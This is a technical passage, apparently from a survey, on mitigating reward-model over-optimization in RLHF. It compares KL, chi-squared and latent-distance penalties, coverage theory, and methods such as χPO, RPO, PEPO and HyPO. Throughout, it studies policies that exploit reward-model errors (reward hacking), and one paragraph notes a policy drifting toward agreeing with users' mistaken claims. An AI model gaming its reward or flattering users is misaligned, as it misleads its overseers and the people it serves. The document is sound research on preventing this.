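When stronger models wrote the preference pairs, a penalty on distance from the SFT outputs discourages the policy from moving towards the responses that labellers judged. If the preference dataset is old, the policy's distance from the labelled responses correctly indicates that the reward model has little evidence about the policy's current style, but penalizing that distance would push the policy towards the style of older models.

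A response that resembles rejected answers usually needs no warning, because its reward is already low. The exception is a response with a fault that both answers in a labelled pair shared, such as invented details. If a competent SFT policy rarely makes that mistake, then of the three measures, only distance from the policy's outputs is likely to flag it.

How reliably a reward model judges a response better than any SFT output depends largely on whether labellers compared excellent responses with each other. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang and colleagues analyse a case in which rewards under the starting policy are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With a KL penalty coefficient of $\eta = 0.1$, the optimal policy draws 63 percent of its responses from the tenth that the proxy scores highest, and with $\eta = 0.03$ it draws 96 percent. They find that a proxy that ranks only the top tenth correctly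 can guide the policy to a nearly optimal win rate at a moderate KL divergence.

If the SFT policy generates both responses in each pair independently, only one pair in a hundred compares two responses from the policy's top tenth. A dataset of 30,000 pairs would contain 300 such comparisons, although 6,000 of its 60,000 responses would come from the top tenth. A distance measure based on individual responses would make this region look much better covered than it is.

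Stronger models can supply more of these comparisons, but Zhang and colleagues warn that a reward model trained naively on their responses may learn superficial features. They instead have a language model turn the differences between responses into a rubric, a written list of criteria that another model checks. Refining the rubric with a pair of responses from a stronger model instead of a weaker one raised the trained policy's win rate from 22.4 to 26.5 percent on health prompts and from 39.1 to 42.2 percent on finance prompts. GPT-4.1 both proposed the rubrics and judged the results, so these gains support using better comparisons but are not independent evidence that people would agree.

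When a prompt is unfamiliar, the SFT outputs are particularly uninformative. Developers generate them on the training prompts, so the policy's answers look typical even if labellers never saw a similar question. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, give a theoretical reason to measure from the labelled data. They bound a reward model's error on a new domain:

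$$\epsilon_{\text{new}} \le \epsilon_{\text{labelled}} + \tfrac{K}{2}\, W_1$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the average probability that the reward model assigns to the wrong choice, $K$ limits how quickly the reward can change between similar inputs, and $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least average movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. If $K = 1$ and the domains are 0.2 apart, the error can rise by at most 0.1. The bound also requires human preferences to change smoothly between the domains. If people judge nearly identical texts by opposite standards, the error can be large even when the distance is tiny.

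In their experiments, how much performance a reward model lost in an unfamiliar domain varied widely. A model trained on formal rewrites of legal questions from Reddit was 71 percent accurate on the original posts, compared with 77 percent for one trained on the originals. For simple explanations translated from English into Chinese, training on the English versions worked just as well as training on the Chinese ones. But a model trained to score short arguments had a correlation of only 0.52 with the true scores of long essays, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on the essays.

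Wu and Choudhury's method, DIAL, trains the embedding so that the labelled and unlabelled domains are hard to tell apart. This helped in most of their tests, but it raised the correlation on essays only to 0.58. Because the training shrinks the distance between domains in the embedding, a small distance there would be poor evidence that the reward is accurate.

### Accuracy by source of the responses

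*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence about authorship. The researchers fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and trained five reward models for it. For a chosen share of the prompts, the fine-tuned policy generated both responses in each pair. For the rest, the responses came from UltraFeedback, the multi-model collection that Dai and colleagues also used. One gold model labelled all the pairs, so the quality standard was the same throughout.

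| Share of training prompts with pairs from the policy | Accuracy on the policy's outputs (%) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| 75% | 65.6 | 73.2 |
| 50% | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| 25% | 61.6 | 75.4 |
| 0% | 58.7 | 76.2 |

The reward model trained on no pairs from the policy was 8.7 points better than chance on the policy's outputs, compared with 16 points when all the pairs came from the policy. Those outputs are by definition typical of the SFT policy, so closeness to SFT outputs is weak evidence of an accurate reward when other models wrote the labelled responses. The two accuracy columns aren't directly comparable, because UltraFeedback pairs may differ more in quality and be easier to rank.

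A mixture worked surprisingly well. Replacing a quarter of the policy's pairs lowered the score on the policy's own outputs by 0.4 points and raised it on UltraFeedback responses by 10.2 points. A reference set therefore doesn't have to match the policy's distribution closely for the reward model to judge the policy well, as long as it includes enough of the policy's responses.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on labelled pairs without a separate reward model, but the trained policy's probabilities imply a reward for any response. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports that these implied rewards lose up to 7 percent in accuracy when a different policy writes the responses, a worse result than for ordinary reward models.

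*Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) tests a more complete set of combinations of training and test sources, but for a different kind of predictor. It trains a model to predict whether an AI agent will complete a task, using attempts by DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Next-80B and GPT-5-mini. The predictor's AUROC, the probability that a successful attempt scores higher than a failed one, averaged 0.86 on the agent that produced its training data and 0.79 on a different agent. Training on two agents raised the AUROC on the third to 0.84, though the larger pool of attempts may account for some of that gain. The predictor learned from task outcomes instead of human preferences, but its scores fit the pattern in Razin and colleagues' results, where accuracy on each source's responses was lowest when the training pairs included none from that source.

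Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that even with unlimited labels, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward can depend on the policy that generated the pairs. In one of their examples, two-thirds of people prefer $y_2$ to $y_1$, and the same share prefer $y_1$ to $y_3$ and $y_3$ to $y_2$. If all three answers are equally common in the pairs, they get equal rewards. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ are equally common but $y_3$ is very rare, $y_2$ scores 0.69 above $y_1$, and $y_3$ lands halfway between them. The reward model then ranks $y_3$ above $y_1$ and below $y_2$, contrary to the majority preference in both cases.

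With enough data, labellers would have judged all three answers many times, so neither measuring distance from the labelled responses nor testing for support would reveal the reward model's error. The error would not occur if people's preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Munos and colleagues avoid it by training a model that takes both responses as input and predicts which one people prefer.

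### Reward models that share a base with the policy

The model a reward model was trained from matters, as does the model that writes the responses. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, an openly available fine-tuned model, with PPO. Some of the reward models started from Tulu models and others from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Both families share a pretrained model but differ in their later training. The table leaves out three deliberately poor reward models. The best-of-16 column gives the average task score when each reward model selects from 16 responses written by the policy before PPO. The PPO column covers a different mix of tasks, on which the policy scored 54.1 before PPO.

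| Reward models | Benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 score | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine based on Tulu, trained on pairs with familiar prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Two based on Tulu, trained on pairs with other prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three based on Llama Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The Llama-based reward models did best on the benchmark and at selecting from the SFT policy's outputs, but worst when they guided training. Differences in the labelled data don't explain this. With the same preference data, SFT policy and settings, PPO scored 59.5 and 60.3 with two Tulu-based reward models and 56.4 with a Llama-based one. A distance from the labelled responses or from the SFT policy's outputs could therefore differ between these runs only because the embeddings differ.

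Malik and colleagues also found that reward models give slightly higher scores to the outputs of their own base model. A bonus that applied equally to every output of the policy would not affect training, which depends on differences in score between responses. But if the bonus is larger for outputs more typical of the base model, it would work a little like a penalty on distance from the SFT outputs. Malik and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

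A low score after PPO can reflect a weak training signal instead of inaccurate rewards. Razin and colleagues prove that training is slow when a reward model gives nearly equal rewards to the responses that the policy is likely to write, even if it ranks them accurately. In their experiments, a perfectly accurate reward model with little variation in its scores improved the policy more slowly than less accurate ones.

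Reward models that write out a verdict show a similar gap between accuracy on a fixed dataset and usefulness in training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), judges that reason first were more accurate on fixed data than judges that answer immediately, but in seven of eight matched settings, training with the immediate judges produced the policy with the higher peak rating from a gold model. The reasoning judges may have been less reliable than the immediate judges as the policy's responses changed during training, but the experiment doesn't establish this as the cause.

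### The missing comparison

The papers that introduce AdvPO, IBL and BSPO do not report an experiment that changes the reference set while keeping the embedding, penalty and reward model fixed. Ono and colleagues' later test of AdvPO doesn't include one either. Razin and colleagues changed the source of the labelled responses, but that also changed the reward model.

We can't rank the three reference sets from the published results for AdvPO, IBL and BSPO, because the methods differ in other ways too. AdvPO applies its penalty to the average of an ordinary embedding, IBL needs InfoRM's compressed embedding, and BSPO changes the values of individual tokens. The experiments also use different policies, preference data, judges and baselines. Dai and colleagues compared BSPO with PPO and reward model ensembles, but not with AdvPO or IBL. If BSPO's margin over PPO is larger than AdvPO's, the reason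 may be the support test, the change to the critic or a weaker PPO baseline. Much of the advantage of InfoRM with IBL over an ordinary reward model comes from the bottleneck, not the SFT outputs.

Researchers could first compare two of the reference sets without reinforcement learning. They could train one reward model on labelled responses from other models, then compute two Mahalanobis distances for each response in a shared test pool. One would use the mean and covariance of the labelled responses, and the other those of an equal number of SFT outputs, all in the same embedding. The informative responses, like A and B, are those far from only the labelled responses or only the SFT outputs. A gold model or human judges could show which of these two groups the reward model ranks less accurately.

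If accuracy were 70 percent in one group and 60 percent in the other, about 350 independent comparisons per group would usually be enough to detect the difference. In the two-dimensional example, fewer than 3,000 SFT outputs would supply 350 that are flagged only by their distance from the labelled responses, and a similar number of labelled responses would supply the opposite group. The labelled responses in the test pool should be held out from the reward model's training, since the model may have memorized those it was trained on.

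For the support test, researchers could fit two copies of the same language model, one to the labelled responses and one to the SFT outputs, and apply the same threshold to both. A later comparison with reinforcement learning would also have to match how much the penalized rewards vary between responses. Subtracting a distance from the reward changes that variation, which could speed up or slow down training, by Razin and colleagues' result, even if the distance were unrelated to the reward's accuracy.

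## How the reference set relates to the KL penalty

The KL penalty measures a policy's distance from a reference set, the reference policy's outputs. The penalty for a response depends only on $\pi(y \mid x)$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$, and neither depends on the preference dataset. A given policy would have the same penalty if developers shuffled all the labels or trained the reward model on ten pairs instead of 30,000.

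The KL penalty therefore protects against reward errors only so far as the reference policy's outputs resemble the labelled responses. If $p_D$ is the distribution that the labelled responses came from, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p_D) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}{p_D(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The penalty limits the first term on the right but not the second. The second term is large if the policy often writes responses that are much more common from the reference policy than in the labelled data. Suppose the SFT policy writes poems and legal advice in equal parts, 99 percent of the labelled responses are poems, and the two sources are otherwise alike. Before training, the KL penalty is zero, but the policy already diverges from the labelled data by 1.6 nats (the unit of divergence for natural logarithms).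 If training made the policy write only poems, its divergence from the labelled data would fall to 0.01 nats, but its divergence from the reference policy would rise to 0.69 nats.

Dai and colleagues argue that because the KL penalty does not depend on where the reward model is reliable, it is hard in practice to find a penalty strength that keeps the policy out of unreliable regions but still lets it explore the reliable ones.

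### From KL divergence to latent distance

The KL penalty compares the probabilities of whole texts, while a Mahalanobis penalty compares their embeddings. The two are related because embedding the responses cannot increase the KL divergence. An embedding can merge different responses but cannot separate identical ones, and merging two responses never raises their contribution:

$$p_1\log\frac{p_1}{q_1} + p_2\log\frac{p_2}{q_2} \;\ge\; (p_1+p_2)\log\frac{p_1+p_2}{q_1+q_2}$$

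Suppose the current policy $p$ answers "Sure" 40 percent of the time and "Certainly" 10 percent, and the reference policy $q$ has these percentages reversed. Counted separately, the two answers contribute a total of 0.42 nats to the KL divergence, but they contribute nothing if the embedding maps them to the same vector. Merging answers in this way cannot increase the divergence, and neither can pooling the responses to different prompts. The divergence between the two policies' latent vectors is therefore at most the average KL divergence that the penalty measures.

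Now suppose that the latent vectors have $k$ coordinates and are normally distributed with the same covariance $\Sigma$ under both policies, but with mean $\mu$ for the reference policy and $m$ for the current one. The normalizing constants cancel, which leaves

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu) - (z-m)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-m)\big] = \tfrac12\big[(k + D^2) - k\big] = \tfrac12 D^2$$

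where $z$ comes from the current policy and $D$ is the Mahalanobis distance between the two means. A policy within $K$ nats of the reference policy can thus shift its mean by at most $\sqrt{2K}$, so a budget of 8 nats caps the shift at 4.

The cap applies to the mean, not to individual responses. In InfoRM's 128-dimensional latent space, a typical SFT output lies 11.3 units from the SFT mean. A mean shift of 4 raises the expected squared distance from 128 to 144, which puts a typical response 12.0 units from the SFT mean. At $\gamma = 0.1$, its IBL penalty rises only from 1.13 to 1.20, but the share of responses beyond the 1 percent outlier threshold rises to about 10 percent.

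KL budgets in practice can be much larger than 8 nats. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) trained summarization policies that ended up 27 to 69 nats from the reference policy, which would allow mean shifts of 7.4 to 11.7.

The cap still holds if the current policy's latent vectors are not normal, as long as the reference policy's are. It can fail if the reference policy has a rare cluster of outputs far from the rest. Suppose 0.1 percent of its outputs lie 30 standard deviations from the others along one coordinate. A policy that writes only responses of this kind has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the reference policy. Its mean has shifted by about 22 Mahalanobis units, but the normal formula caps the shift at 3.7.

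Conversely, a small latent distance does not imply a small KL divergence, even when the distributions are normal. Suppose a response has 20 places where the reference policy is equally likely to use either of two synonyms, and the trained policy always uses the first. The divergence is $20\log 2 \approx 13.9$ nats, so a KL penalty with $\eta = 0.1$ subtracts 1.39 points from the reward. If the embedding ignores the choice of synonym, the latent vectors do not change. A latent penalty therefore restricts the policy's wording much less than a KL penalty does.

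Miao and colleagues' experiments with InfoRM and Llama2-7B fit this account. On Anthropic-Helpful, the policy trained with IBL won 57.0 percent of its comparisons with one trained under a KL penalty, tied 30.0 percent and lost 13.0 percent. On Anthropic-Harmless, it won 30.0 percent, tied 45.8 percent and lost 24.2 percent. Against a policy trained with no penalty, IBL led by 4 points on Anthropic-Helpful and 23 on Anthropic-Harmless. These results suggest that the KL penalty held the policy back on helpful requests, where there was little hacking to prevent, and gave most of the protection that IBL did on harmful ones. A weaker KL penalty might have restricted the policy less on helpful requests, so the comparison also depends on how strong the penalty was.

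### How a small KL hides poor coverage

Suppose the current policy gives a probability of 0.05 to a response that the reference policy gives 0.000001, and otherwise keeps the reference policy's proportions. The KL divergence is

$$0.05\,\log 50{,}000 + 0.95\,\log 0.95 \approx 0.54 - 0.05 = 0.49$$

At $\eta = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.049, so this shift raises the penalized reward if the reward model scores the response at least one point above the others. The optimal policy chooses the response about 6 percent of the time if it scores 1.1 points above the others, and 55 percent of the time if it scores 1.4 points above them. But the labels almost certainly contain no information about the response, because even if all 60,000 responses in a set of 30,000 pairs were answers to this one prompt, the expected number of times the reference policy would write it is only 0.06.

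The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio of the two probabilities instead of its logarithm:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] - 1$$

In the example it is about 2,500, because the rare response alone contributes $0.05 \times 50{,}000$. Some authors include a factor of one half, which gives 1,250.

The ratio matters because it determines how reward errors grow when the policy changes. Let $e(y)$ be the error in the learned reward of a response. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

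$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e| = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\,|e|\right] \le \sqrt{1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^2]}$$

If the reward model overrates the rare response by 5 points and is right about everything else, its root-mean-square error on the reference policy's outputs is 0.005. A test on those outputs would almost never reveal this error. Under the new policy the average error is 0.25, which is 50 times as large and the most the bound allows.

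A limit on KL alone gives no such bound. If the errors have a known maximum $E$, however, Pinsker's inequality implies that the average absolute error can rise by at most $E\sqrt{K/2}$ when the policy is $K$ nats away. This limit reaches $E$ at 2 nats, and beyond that it adds nothing to the known maximum.

### Chi-squared regularization

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use the chi-squared divergence to build a method with a guarantee against over-optimization. They assume that the reference policy generated both responses in every pair, that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that true rewards lie between 0 and a maximum $R$. They also assume that training can reach the best policy under their penalty and that the rewards implied by the candidate policies have a bounded range.

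From these premises they prove that the trained policy falls short of any chosen target policy $\pi^*$ by at most an amount proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi^*)}{n}}, \qquad C(\pi^*) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = 1 + \chi^2(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $n$ is the number of labelled pairs. Only the coverage of the target matters, so the method can compete with a well-covered policy even if the data cover many other policies poorly. Researchers call this single-policy concentrability. The corresponding guarantee for direct preference optimization (DPO) depends on the worst-covered policy that training could produce.

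A target with $C = 4$ needs four times as many labels as one with $C = 1$ for the same guarantee. The theorem doesn't give a usable number of labels, however, because the bound also includes a factor of $e^{2R}$. If rewards span only 2 points, this factor is about 55, which multiplies the required number of labels by about 3,000. The best penalty coefficient also depends on $C(\pi^*)$, which developers don't know. Without it, the bound is proportional to $C/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $\sqrt{C/n}$.

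The guarantee holds because a chi-squared penalty restrains rare responses much more strongly than a KL penalty does. With a coefficient of $\eta$, the optimal policy can multiply a response's probability by at most about $1 + R/\eta$ under the chi-squared penalty and about $e^{R/\eta}$ under the KL penalty. For $R = 1$ and $\eta = 0.1$, these limits are about 11 and 22,000.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small example. The reference policy gives one answer, with a true reward of ½, half the time. Two other answers are much rarer, and one is worth 1 and the other 0. All remaining answers are worth 0. If each rare answer has a probability of 0.0005, about one in seven datasets of 1,000 labelled pairs will contain neither. The labels then cannot show which rare answer is better, and the reward model may rank the two in the wrong order.

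With a coefficient of 0.05, the optimal policy under a KL penalty chooses the worthless long shot 96 percent of the time. Under Huang and colleagues' penalty, it does so 0.5 percent of the time and otherwise gives the safe answer. Tripling the KL coefficient to 0.15 fixes most of the problem, and the policy then gives the safe answer 94 percent of the time. The KL penalty can therefore work here, but it fails badly when the coefficient is three times too small. Huang and colleagues also find that, with the best coefficient for each method, the KL policy's shortfall shrinks exponentially more slowly than their policy's as the dataset grows.

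Their practical method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. In DPO, the implied reward of a response is $\eta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a constant for each prompt. In χPO it is

$$\eta\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} + \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right)$$

plus a constant. The first term comes from the chi-squared penalty and the logarithm from a KL penalty, which Huang and colleagues keep for an algebraic reason. A chi-squared penalty alone can push a response's probability to exactly zero, and the formula then no longer recovers the reward from the policy. The KL term keeps every probability positive. Giving it less weight leaves the guarantee unchanged as long as the weight isn't zero, so it does not provide the protection against over-optimization.

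To test χPO, Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on the TL;DR summarization data and had GPT-4o compare its summaries with a baseline. The table gives the win rates.

| Coefficient | Passes through the data | χPO (%) | DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
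| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

At the standard setting (first row), the difference between χPO and DPO is well within the variation between runs. χPO does better when training lasts too long or the coefficient is too small. Part of this advantage is built into the comparison, because χPO adds its chi-squared term to the KL term, which makes the penalty stronger at the same coefficient. The experiment shows that χPO is much less sensitive to poor settings, but not that it beats a well-tuned DPO. The guarantee doesn't strictly apply here, because the TL;DR pairs are older than the Pythia models and so cannot have come from the reference policy.

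### Covering every policy or only nearby ones

Song and colleagues study how much protection a KL penalty gives when developers measure it on the policy's own samples. Like Huang and colleagues, they analyse the case in which the reference policy wrote the labelled responses, and they take the learned reward to be accurate on average over that policy's outputs. They compare two coverage conditions:

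- Under global coverage, the ratio $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ stays below some constant for every possible policy and response.
- Under KL-ball coverage, the ratio stays below a constant $C_K$ only for policies within $K$ nats of the reference policy.

"The Importance of Online Data: Understanding Preference Fine-tuning via Coverage" proves that DPO needs global coverage. Suppose the reference policy writes two answers equally often and never writes a third. The labelled pairs then contain only the first two. Training can lower the probability of each from 0.50 to 0.45 and give the remaining 0.10 to the third answer. DPO's loss doesn't change, because it depends only on the ratio of the probabilities of the two answers in a pair, but the KL divergence from the reference policy becomes infinite. DPO's derivation starts from a KL penalty, but its loss applies that penalty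 only to responses in the dataset.

Ordinary RLHF samples from the current policy and would immediately penalize the third answer. If the reward model's scores never exceed $B$ in absolute value, Song and colleagues show that the trained policy stays within $2B/\eta$ nats of the reference policy. KL-ball coverage for a ball of that size then guarantees that the policy's shortfall is at most a constant multiple of $C_K\sqrt{\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is the reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's outputs.

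The weaker condition is still hard to meet in practice. With $B = 5$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the ball has a radius of 100 nats. Even a ball with a radius of half a nat contains the policy that raised a response's probability 50,000 times, so $C_K$ is at least 50,000 for that ball. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio can grow exponentially with the KL divergence, and they have to assume that $C_K$ is reasonably small. They conjecture that a KL penalty is too weak for a guarantee that depends only on the target policy's coverage, and Huang and colleagues' example supports this conjecture.

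Song and colleagues' method, HyPO, adds a KL penalty to DPO. The penalty is computed on fresh samples from the policy, which need no new labels. The table shows HyPO's results on TL;DR with two sizes of Pythia model.

| Model | Method | Win rate (%) | KL from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2 | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4 | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4 | 69.0 |
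| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5 | 49.0 |

On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions, a Llama 3 model trained with HyPO had a length-controlled win rate of 30.7 percent, compared with 28.4 percent for DPO. Since the labels and the reference policy stayed the same, these gains come from applying the KL penalty to text the policy generates. HyPO's win rate on TL;DR was still lower than those published for PPO.

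### What the theories assume about the labelled data

The error bound that justifies chi-squared regularization uses the ratio of the policy's probabilities to those of the labelled data, $\pi/p_D$. Huang and colleagues can replace $p_D$ with $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ because they assume that the two are the same. If other models generated the pairs, a chi-squared penalty based on $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ measures distance from the wrong distribution.

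*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) relaxes this assumption. It requires only a known baseline policy whose responses the dataset covers, such as the distribution of the chosen responses. Its theoretical method looks for the policy that does best under an unfavourable reward model, one that fits the labels reasonably well but otherwise gives the policy as small an advantage over the baseline as possible. Under further conditions, the problem reduces to minimizing the DPO loss plus an ordinary SFT loss on the baseline responses, a combination called RPO.

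Liu and colleagues show that the KL coefficient in DPO changes only how strongly each labelled pair affects the update. The added SFT loss also changes the direction of the update, because it raises the probability of the baseline responses themselves. In the example where DPO moved 10 percent of the probability to an unlabelled answer, an SFT loss on the chosen answer would pull that probability back.

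Their bound measures coverage by how much larger errors in reward differences can be for the target and baseline policies than for the labelled pairs. This measure accounts for prompts as well as responses, so unfamiliar prompts count as poorly covered unless the reward model can generalize to them. The bound also contains a term equal to the target policy's KL divergence from the reference policy divided by $\sqrt{n}$. For a target 8 nats from the reference and $n = 10{,}000$ labelled pairs, this term adds 0.08 to the possible shortfall. The main weakness is that the reduction to a simple loss requires a convexity condition on the reward models. Huang and colleagues argue that language models don't satisfy this condition and construct a case in which the combined loss fails without it.

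*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* presents PEPO, a method that doesn't require knowing where the responses came from. PEPO divides the labelled pairs into separate subsets and trains one policy on each with a cautious version of DPO. It then weights each response by the lowest adjusted probability that any of these policies gives it, which favours responses that are likely under all of them. Where the labels provide little information, the policies tend to give different probabilities, and at least one gives a low probability.

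| Method | What the guarantee assumes about the labelled responses | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| χPO | The reference policy wrote them | The penalty is wrong if other models wrote them |
| RPO | They cover a known baseline policy | The practical version needs a convexity condition |
| PEPO | Nothing about which policy wrote them | The guarantee treats every response as separate |

PEPO's guarantee applies only to finite lists of prompts and responses, and the number of labels it requires grows with the square of the number of possible responses. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{45}$ possible ten-token responses. The guarantee therefore cannot explain success on real text, where a policy has to generalize from labelled responses to similar ones.

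The same paper simulates a mismatch between the labelled data and the reference policy. Of three possible responses, the second is the best, with an average reward of 1.5 against 1 for each of the others. It makes up 93 percent of the labelled responses, but the reference policy almost always produces the third and gives the second a probability of 0.00025. χPO fails to settle on the second response, even though that response's reward is by far the most accurately estimated. DPO also fails, because it is prone to overrating the two responses with few labels. PEPO finds the best response once the dataset is large enough.

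The penalties for always choosing the best response explain χPO's failure. The chi-squared divergence of that policy is only 0.075 from the labelled data but 3,999 from the reference policy. With the simulation's coefficient of 0.001, the penalty relative to the reference policy is 2 points by Huang and colleagues' definition, while the gain in true reward is at most 0.5. The KL divergence from the reference policy is 8.3 nats, so the KL penalty with the same coefficient is less than 0.01 points. A chi-squared penalty is therefore better than KL when the reference policy resembles the source of the labels, and can be much worse when it doesn't.

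One possible repair is to replace $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ with a fitted behavior policy β, but small errors in β multiply over a long response. If β underestimates every token's probability by 5 percent, the ratio for a 300-token response is too large by a factor of several million. A token-level support test avoids this problem because it doesn't multiply the probabilities together.

In Dai and colleagues' gold-model experiments, the starting policy, Alpaca-7B, had not written the labelled responses. This mismatch may also help explain why BSPO did well against KL penalties of several strengths. A KL penalty towards the starting policy discourages movement towards the labelled responses, but BSPO allows it as long as every token is supported. If Alpaca-7B had written the responses itself, a well-tuned KL penalty might have performed closer to BSPO.

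With UltraFeedback pairs and larger language models, PEPO did better than both alternatives. The table gives each method's win rate against the initial model on AlpacaEval 2.0 at its best point in training.

| Initial model | PEPO (%) | χPO (%) | DPO with an SFT loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.1 | 70.7 | 69.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2 | 82.8 | 72.4 |

χPO still improved both models substantially, so the mismatch was far less harmful here than in the simulation. PEPO's lead may owe something to combining several policies, which can improve results even without any problem of coverage. Choosing the best point in training also removes much of the harm that over-optimization would have done to the other two methods. A comparison using pairs written by the initial model would help to separate these explanations.

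### What the KL term still does

Huang and colleagues cite the first gold-model experiments, by Gao and colleagues, as evidence that KL regularization doesn't make a policy cautious enough. If the gold reward depends only on the distance from the starting policy, as in the curves that Gao and colleagues fitted, a KL penalty can determine how far the policy moves before training stops, but it can't increase the gold reward at a given distance.

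Most newer methods nevertheless keep a KL term, for different reasons.

| Method | Its own protection | KL term | What the KL term does |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPO | Pessimism based on the labelled pairs | Yes | Limits changes that the embedding doesn't register |
| IBL | Latent distance from SFT outputs | No, IBL takes its place | – |
| BSPO | Low values for unsupported tokens | Not in its theoretical policy update | – |
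| χPO | Chi-squared penalty | Yes | Keeps all probabilities positive |
| RPO | SFT loss on baseline responses | Yes | Gives the best policy a simple formula |
| PEPO | Agreement among several policies | Yes | Preserves abilities from earlier training |
| HyPO | KL penalty on the policy's own samples | Yes | Provides the protection itself |

The KL term in AdvPO matters for flaws that the reward model cannot detect. Under a KL penalty alone, the optimal policy satisfies

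$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\; e^{(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))/\eta}$$

so two responses with equal scores keep the same relative frequency that they had under the reference policy. Suppose an accurate summary and an inaccurate one share an embedding, so that AdvPO cannot tell them apart, and the SFT policy writes the accurate one 19 times as often. Without a KL term, nothing in the objective would stop the policy from reversing the proportions. With one, the ratio stays at 19 to 1 at the optimum, unless developers move the reference policy during training.

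A KL term also responds to changes in frequency that IBL misses. In the earlier example, where training raises the rate of agreement with a user's mistaken claim from 10 to 100 percent, the KL divergence rises by $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ nats. At $\eta = 0.1$, this adds a penalty of only 0.23 points, so the policy will still shift toward agreement if the reward model overrates it by more than about a quarter of a point.

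## Refreshing the set with new human labels

A policy that keeps improving will eventually write responses unlike any that labellers have compared, although a KL penalty slows this. Developers can penalize those responses, but that only keeps the policy away from them. They can instead pay people to label some, which gives the reward model evidence about them.

### The loop

Each round of refreshing has five steps:

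1. Sample pairs of responses from the current policy.
2. Ask people to choose the better response in each pair.
3. Retrain the reward model.
4. Recompute the reference set.
5. Optimize the policy again, then return to the first step.

Retraining changes the network that produces the embeddings, so developers have to pass all the old labelled responses through the new network, along with the new ones, before they recompute AdvPO's matrix $M$ or a mean and covariance. Even if retraining merely swapped the coordinates for detail and tone, along with their weights, the old matrix would give the wrong uncertainties, although every score would stay the same. For example, if $M$ was 10,000 along detail and 100 along tone, a response 4 units out in detail had an uncertainty of 0.04, ignoring the constant $b$. With the old matrix and the new embedding, the same response would get 0.4. A training step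 takes roughly three times as much computation as a forward pass, so after five passes through the data, embedding every response once more adds about 7 percent to the computation used for retraining.

Penalty strengths and thresholds also need to be reset. If the new reward model's scores vary twice as much, the old penalty is half as strong relative to them. BSPO's threshold is a probability, so its meaning doesn't change, but new data can change which tokens pass even if no labels are removed. A token with a probability of 0.00015 under β drops to 0.000075, below the threshold of 0.0001, if the new data doubles the number of responses that reach the same point in the text and none of the new ones use that token.

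A frozen embedding avoids most of this work. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DEPO, a preference-collection method that computes all its embeddings with the original SFT model, so each new pair needs only a small update to a stored matrix. But the labels never shape the embedding, so distances may reflect differences between responses that are unrelated to their quality.

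### Early practice

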